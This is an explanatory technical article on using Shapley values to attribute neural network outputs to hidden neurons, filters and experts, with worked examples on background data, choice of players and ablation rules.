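# Attributing model outputs to hidden neurons with Shapley values: method, background data and the stability of rankings

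## Hidden neurons, Shapley values and background data

An artificial neural network takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. It does this through thousands or millions of small intermediate computing units, called hidden neurons. Attribution to hidden neurons is the attempt to quantify how much each one contributed to a given output.

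The Shapley value is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among those who took part. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it to attribute a model's output to its inputs, such as a loan applicant's income or the pixels of a photograph. The same calculation works for hidden neurons, but it depends on some decisions that researchers must make themselves.

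### Units, layers and activations

The simplest unit is a neuron, which Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, write as $y = f(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. The neuron multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function $f$ to produce its activation $y$. A common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the network's input.

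Each layer of neurons takes the previous layer's activations as input. The network is therefore a chain of functions, which *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) writes as $f = f^{(K)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

In image networks, many hidden units are convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it produces a map of activations rather than the single number a plain neuron produces. Language models have attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and some also have experts, which are sub-networks of which only a few run for any given word. The term "hidden unit" covers all of these. A network can have many hidden units; Inception-v3, the image classifier studied in *Neuron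 Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), has 17,216 filters before its final scores.

The units with the largest activations don't necessarily affect the output most, because a later layer can multiply a large activation by a tiny weight, or another unit can cancel it. Units also interact. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help the network when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. A number that describes one neuron by itself can't capture this interaction, which is the main reason to use a theory about groups.

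### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of them. A subset $S$ is a coalition and $v(S)$ is its payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. Suppose the company knows the profit for every possible set of employees. How much of the total should it credit to each person? Shapley's answer for player $i$ is

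$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$: how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction is a weight, and it looks arbitrary until one writes the same quantity another way. Let the players arrive one at a time, note the change in payoff at the moment $i$ walks in, and average over every possible order of arrival $\pi$:

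$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in the order $\pi$. For a given coalition $S$, the number of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ is $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$, since the members of $S$ can arrive in any order first and everyone else in any order afterwards. That is the numerator of the weight in the subset form.

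In an example with two hidden units, the payoff is 0 when neither unit works, 4 when only unit 1 works, 2 when only unit 2 works, and 10 when both work.

| Order of arrival | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 6 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2, which add up to the payoff of 10. Two simpler schemes give credits that don't add up to 10. Switching off one unit at a time in the full network gives unit 1 a credit of 10 − 2 = 8 and unit 2 a credit of 10 − 4 = 6, for a total of 14. Trying each unit alone gives credits of 4 and 2, which leaves 4 unassigned. That 4 comes only from having both units on, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

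A second example, from Li and Cui, is closer to a real network. It assigns credit to the three inputs of a single ReLU neuron, which in a deep network would be activations from the layer below. The inputs are −1, 2 and −1, the weights are 1, 2 and 3, the bias is −1, and an absent input counts as zero. The weighted inputs are then −1, 4 and −3, the total with the bias is −1, and the neuron outputs 0. In three of the six orders in which the inputs can be added, the second input raises the total above zero and the third later brings it back down. Averaging over all six orders gives values of −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6, which sum to 0, as they should. Removing one input at a time from the full set would give the second input no credit, because the neuron outputs 0 with or without it.

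The subset form has $2^{n-1}$ terms for each player. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, that number has more than 5,000 digits, so Shapley values at that scale have to be estimated rather than computed exactly.

### Four properties and one easily forgotten term

Shapley justified the rule by listing axioms that a fair division should satisfy and proving that only this rule satisfies them all. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) states these axioms in a form that suits machine learning.

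Efficiency requires that $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For neurons, the credits add up to the working network's payoff minus its payoff with every player switched off.

Under the symmetry axiom, two players receive equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither. Two neurons that do the same job therefore share the credit equally, even if the network would work just as well without one of them.

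A null player, one that never changes the payoff when it joins a coalition, receives a Shapley value of zero. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. This property ensures that such a neuron gets no credit for what other neurons contribute.

Additivity means that if two games with the same players have payoffs $v$ and $v'$, each player's value in the game with payoff $v + v'$ is the sum of its values in the separate games. A neuron's credit on two test images together is then the sum of its credits on each. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that several hospitals could use this property to compute the neurons' contributions on their own patients and pool the results without sharing any data. Dividing a payoff by a constant also divides the values by it, so a neuron's value for accuracy over a whole test set is the average of its values on each image. Credit for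 behaviour over a dataset is called global attribution, and credit for one output on one input is called local attribution.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives Shapley's original three axioms rather than four, because its efficiency axiom includes the null player condition. Under this axiom, if only the members of some group $T$ affect the payoff, their values must sum to $v(T)$. Adding a null player to $T$ leaves $v(T)$ unchanged, so the null player's value must be zero.

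That version omits $v(\emptyset)$ because game theorists usually stipulate that an empty coalition earns nothing. Although harmless for companies, this assumption is doubtful for networks, because a network with all its hidden units switched off still produces some output. If the bias in Li and Cui's example is changed from −1 to +1, the neuron outputs 1 with all three inputs and also 1 with none, so the three Shapley values sum to 0 even though the output is 1.

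Ghorbani and Zou write the sum of their Shapley values as $V(N)$, the full network's performance, and omit the empty term, $V(\emptyset)$. This matters little for accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand categories, because a guess among that many is almost always wrong. With two equally common classes, however, a network that always gives the same answer still scores 50 per cent, so the units' values sum to the full network's accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

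People usually mean these properties when they call Shapley values fair or principled. The properties constrain how to divide a given $v$. A neural network does not come with a $v$, and the properties do not help to choose one.

### SHAP and the feature that cannot be missing

The best-known construction of $v$ is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are the model's input features and the payoff is the model's output for one input $x$, so SHAP is a local attribution method. Everything in this part concerns inputs.

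Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when some features are missing, but a model with ten inputs cannot run on nine. An older method, Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every subset of features. This is impractical for a large network, and it compares many different models with one another. Lundberg and Lee keep the one trained model and average over the values the missing features might have had. They define $v(S)$ as $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the expected output over inputs $z$ that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$.

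This conditional expectation is hard to estimate, because few examples in any dataset match $x$ on, say, six features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest a shortcut that treats the present and absent features as independent. One keeps the present features at their values in $x$, fills the gaps with values from other examples, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = E_{z}\bigl[f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

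Here $x_S$ stands for the features that keep their values and $z_{\bar S}$ for those that take their values from $z$. Boetius and colleagues still treat this marginal version as standard in 2026. The marginal and conditional versions can differ in what they count as a contribution. Chen and colleagues note that the conditional version spreads credit among correlated features even when the model does not directly use all of them.

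The background data are the examples that supply the fill-in values. A reference is one such example, or a single fixed vector used in its place. According to the SHAP documentation, the package simulates a missing feature by replacing it with values from the background dataset. If that dataset is a single row of zeros, a missing feature is set to zero. For larger problems, the documentation recommends using a single reference value or summarizing the data by clustering, which reduces the number of model runs.

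A toy model that multiplies two features illustrates the procedure. The input is (3, 4), so the output is 12, and the background data are the rows (1, 2) and (1, 0).

- With both features absent, the model runs on the two background rows and outputs 2 and 0, so $v(\emptyset) = 1$.
- With only the first feature present it runs on (3, 2) and (3, 0), which average to 3.
- With only the second present it runs on (1, 4) twice, which gives 4.

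The first feature contributes 2 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second. The second feature contributes 3 if it is added first and 9 if it is added second. The Shapley values are the averages, 5 and 6. They sum to 11, which is the model's output of 12 minus its average output of 1 over the background. Replacing the two background rows with a single row of zeros changes the values to 6 and 6, even though the model and the input are the same.

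Lundberg and Lee call the empty coalition's payoff the base value. It is the prediction one would make without knowing any feature, and the SHAP values sum to the difference between it and the actual output. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, so a feature exactly at its background average has a SHAP value of zero, however large its weight. (The base value in this case must be $b + \sum_i w_i E[x_i]$. The corollary in the 2017 paper gives only $b$, which makes the sum correct only if the average terms cancel.) A SHAP value is therefore always a comparison with the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different background distribution defines a different value function, and so changes which Shapley values are being estimated.

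Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness theorem. Suppose an explanation is a base value plus one term per feature, and suppose it meets three conditions:

- the terms add up to the model's output (local accuracy);
- a feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness);
- a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition (consistency).

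Under the theorem's conditions, the terms are the Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the theorem takes the value function as fixed and leaves open which one to choose. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that SHAP gives the one right explanation.

### What carries over to hidden units

Covert and colleagues classify 26 explanation methods by how each removes features, what model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects. Choosing the Shapley value settles only how to summarise the effects. An analyst must still decide how to remove features and which behaviour to measure and, for hidden units, must first decide which units count as players in the Shapley game.

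Input features often come with a ready-made list of players, such as one per column of a table, but inside a network the analyst has to choose them. The players can be single neurons or whole filters, taken from one layer or from all layers at once, and these choices define different games.

The payoff is also open to choice. It can be one output for one photograph or accuracy over thousands of photographs, and it need not be a single number. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses a set of 32 images as the payoff for a network that generates faces.

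The absence rule sets what a switched-off unit passes to the rest of the network. Background data can supply this value too, since every background example produces an activation at every hidden unit. Other options are zero and the unit's average activation, which Ghorbani and Zou use for their filters. A ranking of neurons by Shapley value depends on the choice of players, payoff and absence rule.

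## Turning hidden neurons into players of a game

Researchers set up the game for hidden units in two main ways. In a single-layer game, the players are the activations of one layer, and the rest of the network is the model to explain. In a whole-network game, the players are units from every layer, and researchers switch them off as the network runs. The same neuron can get different credit in the two games, even for the same input.

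### The single-layer game

Cutting a network after layer $l$ gives two functions. The lower one maps an input to the activations of layer $l$, and the upper one maps those activations to the output. The upper function is an ordinary model whose input features are neurons, so the SHAP construction applies to it unchanged.

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, define this game for a tool that searches for inputs that flip a classifier's decision. If $M_{>l}$ is the upper function, the payoff of a coalition $U$ of neurons takes four steps to compute:

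1. Run the explained input up to the cut and record its activation vector $z$.
2. Run every background example up to the cut and record the set $B$ of their activation vectors.
3. For each background vector $\tilde z$ in $B$, build a mixed vector that takes the neurons in $U$ from $z$ and all other neurons from $\tilde z$.
4. Feed each mixed vector to $M_{>l}$, read off one output $o$, such as the score for "dog", and average the results.

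In symbols,

$$v(U) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{\tilde z \in B} \bigl[M_{>l}(z_U;\, \tilde z_{\bar U})\bigr]_o,$$

where $\bar U$ is the set of neurons outside $U$. The Shapley formula then gives each neuron its value. The toy model from the previous section, which multiplied 3 by 4, becomes a single-layer game if 3 and 4 are the activations of two hidden neurons and the upper function multiplies them. With background activations of (1, 2) and (1, 0), the neurons' values are again 5 and 6.

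As with SHAP on inputs, the values sum to the output for the explained input minus the average output over the background data. This total is the same at every layer, because the upper function returns the network's normal output whenever all the activations it receives come from a single example. If a photograph scores 9 for "dog" and the background photographs average 2, the values of the neurons in the third layer sum to 7, and so do those in the eighth.

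Adding up values from different layers counts the same difference more than once, because each layer's values already account for all of it. Values are also hard to compare between layers of different widths. A total of 7 averages 0.7 per neuron in a layer of ten and 0.007 in a layer of a thousand, so neurons in narrow layers tend to look more important.

The layer totals agree only if the background activations at every layer come from the same examples. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between hidden layers, describes a problem with using each layer's average activation as the reference. Feeding one layer's average forward usually does not produce the next layer's average, so the credit totals at successive layers stop matching.

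Skip connections, which carry activations around one or more layers, also complicate the cut. If one bypasses layer $l$, the upper function needs a second input. The analyst must then decide whether to treat this second input as a player too, fix it at its value for the example being explained, or vary it with the background.

Hong and colleagues finally give each neuron a single influence score by averaging the absolute values of its Shapley values over the outputs. In a network with two outputs, a neuron with values of +3 and −3 scores 3. These scores no longer sum to the change in any output, and they don't show which class's output a neuron raises.

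### The whole-network game

In Ghorbani and Zou's game, the players are filters from all layers of an image network. To evaluate a coalition $S$, Ghorbani and Zou hold the output of every filter outside $S$ at its average, leave the weights unchanged, and run the network on a set of images. The payoff $V(S)$ is the network's score on those images.

In a single-layer game, a present unit therefore keeps the activation it had for the explained input. In the whole-network game, the network recomputes that activation, so it changes when units in earlier layers are switched off.

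Ghorbani and Zou treat $V$ as a black box that takes a network and returns a number. Besides overall accuracy, they use recall for one class, the share of that class's images that the network labels correctly. For a network that classifies faces by gender, they use accuracy on PPB, a set of photographs balanced across four groups by gender and race. For a network under attack, $V$ is the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images.

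The choice of payoff changed which filters ranked highest. The rank correlation between the filters' values for the attack payoff and for accuracy was only 0.3. The correlation is low partly because the attack payoff is defined to subtract accuracy, so by additivity a filter's value for the attack payoff also subtracts its value for accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou omit the term $V(\emptyset)$ from the sum of the Shapley values. In any order of arrival, each marginal contribution starts from the payoff at which the last one ended, so the contributions add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$. No formula could make the values always sum to $V(N)$ while keeping the null-player property. If a network scores 50 per cent no matter which filters work, every filter is a null player with a value of zero, so the values sum to zero although $V(N)$ is 50 per cent.

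Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, had already dealt with this by subtracting the empty network's score in the payoff, $v(S) = m(S) - m(\emptyset)$, where $m$ is a measure such as accuracy. Their networks were much smaller; one classified MNIST handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 40 neurons. When a network has only one hidden layer, the single-layer and whole-network games have the same players, and they are identical if they also use the same payoff and absence rule.

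Stier and colleagues trace the idea back to Keinan and colleagues, who used Shapley values in 2004 to analyse the effects of lesions in biological neural networks, and to Leon, who used them in 2014 to prune very small artificial ones.

Stier and colleagues raise doubts about the approach because accuracy is not superadditive, meaning that two separate groups of neurons can score less together than the sum of their separate scores. They conclude that symmetry, efficiency and additivity are hard to establish for such a payoff. This worry seems unnecessary, because all three properties follow from the Shapley formula for any payoff, and the cancellation argument above does not depend on superadditivity. However, extra neurons do not always help, so the full network need not be the best coalition, and some neurons can have negative values.

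Their other doubt, which is harder to dismiss, is that the Shapley value averages over every coalition, but some coalitions in a network may not be meaningful. If all the units in one layer are off and no skip connection bypasses it, no information about the input reaches the output, whichever units in the other layers are on. Stier and colleagues suggest using the economist Roger Myerson's version of the game, in which only connected players can cooperate.

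### One output, a whole dataset or an entire image

Either game can have a local or a global payoff. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025), for example, uses a global payoff, the model's predictive power on a fixed dataset. Its players are the neurons of one layer in a network that learns a function for each connection.

The choice of global payoff can change a neuron's value. Suppose the correct class scores 5, its closest rival scores 3, and a neuron raises the 5 to 6. The neuron changes the output but not the accuracy, because the network was already right. A neuron can therefore have a large average effect on scores but a Shapley value near zero when the payoff is accuracy.

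Averaging local values over a dataset also requires a decision about signs. A neuron with a value of +2 on half the images and −2 on the other half averages zero, although it affects every image. Averaging the absolute values gives 2. Apollo Research had the same problem with a different attribution method and used the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. Neither average sums to the output as the signed values do, so an analyst has to choose between preserving that sum and counting effects that would otherwise cancel.

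The payoff $V$ can also be an array, such as an image. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* introduces "Shapley Modes" for this case. They use the usual average over orders of arrival, but the subtraction happens element by element. Each element of a unit's Shapley Mode is the ordinary Shapley value for a game whose payoff is the corresponding element of the output.

For example, two units might produce a two-pixel image that is (0, 0) with both units off, (4, 0) with only unit 1 on, (2, 6) with only unit 2 on, and (10, 6) with both on. The Shapley Mode of unit 1 is then (6, 0) and that of unit 2 is (4, 6), so unit 1 affects only the first pixel. Computing a value for each pixel needs no extra runs of the network, because each run produces every pixel, but it takes more memory.

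The researchers applied this to a face-image generator with 1,987 filters. Filters in the first layer contributed mostly to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer supplied red, green and blue. Image classifiers typically show the reverse order, with edges first.

They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, on nine tasks in arithmetic, language identification and recall of capital cities. In the first six layers, an expert that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In later layers, this held only for tasks in the same domain, such as addition and subtraction. The tests were small, with 30 problems for each type of arithmetic and 15 sentences per language, so the contrast between early and late layers is more credible than any single expert's score.

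A payoff can also vary over time. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues gave each unit a separate value at every time step (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, 2024). In their simplest example, a neuron adds up 30 sine waves, and each wave's contribution is the wave itself. If the neuron doubles the total, each contribution doubles. If the neuron passes the total through tanh, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1, each contribution becomes a distorted wave whose shape depends on all the other waves. The contributions still sum exactly to the neuron's output.

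They then analysed a network that had learned to continue a chaotic time series. One unit made a large contribution to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated, so a plot of activations would not have revealed its importance.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the Shapley axioms themselves to payoffs with several components, although it does so for input features.

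### Where the two games disagree

The simplest disagreement arises when a unit $a$ feeds a unit $b$, which feeds the output. Each unit passes its value on unchanged, and a switched-off unit outputs 0. With both units on, $a$, $b$ and the output all equal 1.

Cutting the network after $a$ gives a game with one player. The output is 1 with $a$ and 0 without it, so $a$ gets a credit of 1. Cutting after $b$ likewise gives $b$ a credit of 1. In the whole-network game, the output is 1 only when both units are on. Whichever unit is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a credit of one half.

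In this case the values in the two games differ only in scale, as they do in larger networks without nonlinear functions, biases or skip connections. The output of such a network is a sum over paths that pass through one unit in each hidden layer, and switching off any unit on a path removes that path's contribution. The whole-network game splits each contribution equally among the units on its path. If absent units output zero in both games, each unit's whole-network value is its single-layer value divided by the number of hidden layers, so the two rankings are identical.

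Nonlinear units can change the ranking. Suppose $a$ outputs 1 and feeds two units in the next layer. Unit $p$ copies $a$, and unit $c$ computes $\max(0, 1 - a)$, so $c$ outputs 0 when $a$ is present and 1 when $a$ is absent. The output is $p + c$, and absent units again output zero.

| Unit | Single-layer value | Whole-network value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1/2 |

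The single-layer game gives $c$ nothing, because its activation for this input is already zero and replacing it with zero changes nothing. In the whole-network game, $c$ is worth as much as $p$, since it produces the output in every coalition that lacks $a$. (The layer totals differ here, at 0 and 1, because setting $a$ to zero does not set both $p$ and $c$ to zero.)

This example supports Ghorbani and Zou's objection that single-layer scores leave out interactions between neurons in different layers. The layers above the cut still run, so their nonlinear functions affect the result. But no coalition in a single-layer game has units missing from two layers at once, so the scores cannot show that $c$ is a backup for $a$.

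There is still a good case for the single-layer game. Because $c$ was silent on this input, someone who wants to know what produced the output has reason to say that $c$ contributed nothing. The credit of one half describes what $c$ would do if the network were damaged, which is useful to someone planning to remove parts of the network but doesn't explain this output.

The single-layer game is also less sensitive to how many steps an engineer divides a computation into. Adding a third copying unit between $a$ and $b$ in the chain lowers their whole-network values from one half to one third, although the network still computes the same thing. Their single-layer values stay at 1. *Shapley Flow* (2020) makes a similar point about causal graphs of input variables. It assigns credit to edges and requires each edge's credit to stay the same wherever the analyst draws the boundary of the explanation.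 Otherwise, adding detail to the graph could change the credit upstream even if the model stayed the same.

The single-layer game also takes less compute, because it has fewer players and the lower layers run only once per example. But the whole-network game is more natural for a ranking that covers all layers, because it divides a single total among all the units.

### Redundant neurons and the size of a player

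The choice of players matters just as much within one layer. Consider three hidden units with the output

$$y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.6\,h_3,$$

where all three units are active at 1 and an absent unit outputs 0. Either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is enough to bring the first term to its maximum. Whichever of them arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The value of $h_3$ is 0.6, and the three values sum to the output of 1.6.

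Removing one unit at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and 0.6. These effects alone would lead one to conclude that $h_1$ and $h_2$ do nothing, although removing both has a larger effect than removing $h_3$. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability methods built on counterfactual interventions systematically miss causes of this kind. The paper also warns that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In the backup example, switching off $a$ changes $p$, and switching off $p$ changes the output, but switching off $a$ does not change the output.

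Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar gap in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 by itself barely changed the score, but the same neuron ranked first when they estimated Shapley values by silencing many combinations of neurons.

Shapley values avoid giving redundant neurons zero, but they don't reveal that the neurons are redundant. Three different functions of two active units all give values of 0.5 and 0.5:

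| Output | Shapley values | Loss from removing $h_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| $0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $h_1 h_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The units are interchangeable in the first row, independent in the second, and both necessary in the third. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* acknowledges that individual contributions cannot show such dependence and proposes analysing pairs of units as well. The information is lost because each unit gets a single number and the numbers must add up to a fixed total. A commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected the requirement of a fixed total, while the reply defended it, arguing that numbers without such a bound hardly count as attributions.

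Redundancy also makes the ranking depend on how neurons are grouped into players. When the three units are separate players, $h_3$ ranks first with 0.6. If the analyst treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a single player, the pair gets 1 and $h_3$ falls to second place, although the network is unchanged. If ten redundant neurons replaced $h_1$ and $h_2$, each would get only 0.1. Neurons that share an essential function can therefore rank last individually.

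When several units are merged into one player, that player's Shapley value is not always the sum of the units' separate values. If the output is 1 when three units are all present and 0 otherwise, each unit gets one third. Merging two of them leaves two players with equal shares, so the merged pair gets one half rather than two thirds.

In the convolutional layers of an image network, a player can be a whole filter or a single position in a filter's activation map. Ghorbani and Zou treat each filter as one player and switch off its whole map together. Hong and colleagues flatten the layer, so that every position in every map is a separate player. A layer with 64 filters and maps of 32 by 32 positions has 64 players under the first method and 65,536 under the second.

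Stier and colleagues let any non-overlapping parts of a network be players. These can include whole layers, provided that skip connections carry the signal around a missing layer. Players can also be smaller than a neuron. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut individual connections in their game-playing network, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though silencing neuron 0 completely, with all 11 of its connections, had done almost nothing. Removing one connection can therefore do more harm than removing the whole neuron, and testing only neurons would have missed the network's most critical connection. The estimated Shapley values of the connections also pointed to the self-connection as the main source of neuron 0's importance.

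### Are neurons the right players?

All these choices assume that the players are parts of the network as its designers built it. A layer's activations can also be treated as a point in space, and the neurons are one possible set of axes for describing it.

Take two neurons with activations $(z_1, z_2) = (1, 1)$ and an output of $y = z_1 + z_2$. With zero as the reference, each neuron gets a credit of 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

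$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The same point is now $(\sqrt 2, 0)$ and the same output is $\sqrt 2\, u_1 = 2$, which gives $u_1$ a credit of 2 and $u_2$ a credit of 0. Adjusting the next layer's weights to the new coordinates leaves every output unchanged, so the credits (1, 1) and (2, 0) describe the same computation.

Apollo Research consider this a serious problem because, in their view, hidden layers have no obvious privileged set of axes. They propose that if one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should receive all the credit, as $u_1$ does here. They use this requirement to argue for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each coordinate along a straight line from a reference to the actual activations. But integrated gradients still depends on the choice of axes, and it also gives (1, 1)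 for the original neurons in this example.

Apollo Research point out in the comments that the requirement has a limit. For a single input, the direction that matters is trivially the direction of its own activation vector. Every input would then have its own "feature", which wouldn't show how the network reuses the same directions for many inputs, so finding better axes than the neurons takes a whole dataset.

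The case for treating neurons as players is stronger than the rotation example suggests, because a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neurons' own axes. ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above, applying ReLU in the new coordinates and rotating back gives (0, 0). A rotation before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. The rotation objection is stronger for activation vectors that pass from layer to layer without a nonlinear function acting on each coordinate. Neurons are also practical players because an engineer can make a network smaller by deleting a filter or an expert, whereas deleting a direction means editing many weights and saves little.

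Treating neurons as players doesn't guarantee that each one stands for something a person would recognise. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) explains that a network representing more independent concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept a perpendicular direction. Neurons then often respond to several concepts, and concepts often involve several neurons. Knauer and Rodner searched the 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons that respond to a single type of medical diagnosis. Most showed no clear preference, and the most selective scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one concept.

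A neuron that responds to several concepts still has a well-defined Shapley value, but that value combines everything the neuron does for the chosen payoff. Neurons are reasonable players for asking which parts a network depends on, but less suitable for asking which ideas it uses. For the second question, an analyst may prefer directions in activation space found with extra models such as sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as combinations of a larger set of features. Knauer and Rodner note that training such models is expensive.

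### Explaining a probe instead of the network

Some researchers compute Shapley values for neurons without using either game. They train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations, and then use Shapley values to explain the probe. The players are still hidden neurons, but the payoff comes from the probe rather than the network.

Knauer and Rodner, in one of their comparison methods, train a logistic regression for each diagnosis on TabPFN's activations and pick the neuron with the largest average absolute SHAP value. The regression relies on this neuron most to recognise the diagnosis, but the SHAP value does not measure the neuron's effect on TabPFN's own predictions, such as whether a patient will need intensive care.

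In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) train classifiers to recognise concepts such as "mammal" from the activations of image networks. They use the networks' gradients only to choose which regions of the activation maps to train on. To estimate a neuron's Shapley value, they randomise the neurons outside a coalition and retrain the concept classifier each time. The value therefore measures how much a neuron helps a newly trained classifier recognise the concept, given what other neurons already provide, rather than how much it contributes to the original network's output.

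The difference is clearest for a neuron that perfectly indicates whether an image contains a mammal but whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can rely on it completely, so the neuron may get the highest value. But its value is zero in both the single-layer and the whole-network game, because its activation cannot affect the output. Fakhar and colleagues cite similar research in macaques, where task information was readable from brain regions that played no causal part in the task.

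Probes are still a sensible way to find where information about a concept is available. But Shapley values computed for a probe's output are evidence about the network's own output only to the extent that the network uses its activations as the probe does.

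## What it means to switch a neuron off

A switched-off neuron still passes some number to the next layer, and the rule for choosing that number determines what the Shapley values measure.

| What an absent unit outputs | Question the values answer |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would the network lose if an engineer deleted the unit? |
| Its mean over a dataset | What does the unit add by departing from its usual level? |
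| Its activation on background examples | Why does this output differ from the outputs on those examples? |
| A value drawn to fit the units still present | What does the unit's activation reveal about the output? |
| The constant that does least damage | How well could the network do without the unit's information? |

### Zero and the mean

The simplest way to switch a neuron off is to set its output to zero. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* does this for neurons and filters, and leaves a switched-off expert out of the computation. Zeroing suits someone who plans to shrink a network, because a deleted filter also adds nothing to the next layer's sums.

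Replacing a neuron's output with zero can also damage the network's output when the neuron carries no information about the input. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every photograph. Its output doesn't help distinguish one photograph from another, but training has fitted the next layer's weights and biases to that 5, so replacing it with zero may ruin the network's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which analyses attention heads, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation (ablation means switching a component off) removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The neuron that always outputs 5 therefore gets no credit under mean ablation but may get a lot under zero ablation.

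Ghorbani and Zou switch a filter off by replacing its output with its mean over a set of validation images. This stops the filter from passing on information about the image and keeps the average signal leaving that layer the same. Zeros would change that average. One drawback of the mean is that the unit may never produce that value. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half the images and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5.

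The two rules differ little when the means are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on hidden units in several language models. For each of many grammatical phenomena, the researchers switched off the most relevant 1 per cent of units, first with zeros and then with a typical activation on grammatical sentences. The accuracy losses under the two rules correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two rules substituted nearly the same value. GPT-2's means were often well away from zero. Checking the means before choosing a rule takes little computation.

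Some researchers choose zero ablation for practical reasons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that zero ablation of neurons gave steadier results than mean ablation. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. But a method that produces larger or steadier effects is not necessarily more accurate, since part of the effect may come from removing the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

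### Averaging outputs or averaging activations

The background rule averages the network's outputs over the background examples. Running the network once on the averaged background activations is faster but gives different values if the network is nonlinear.

Take two hidden units whose output is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3),$$

with activations (2, 2) on the explained input, so that the output is 1. The background has two references, (0, 0) and (2, 0).

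| Reference | Value of $h_1$ | Value of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Average of these values | 0.25 | 0.75 |
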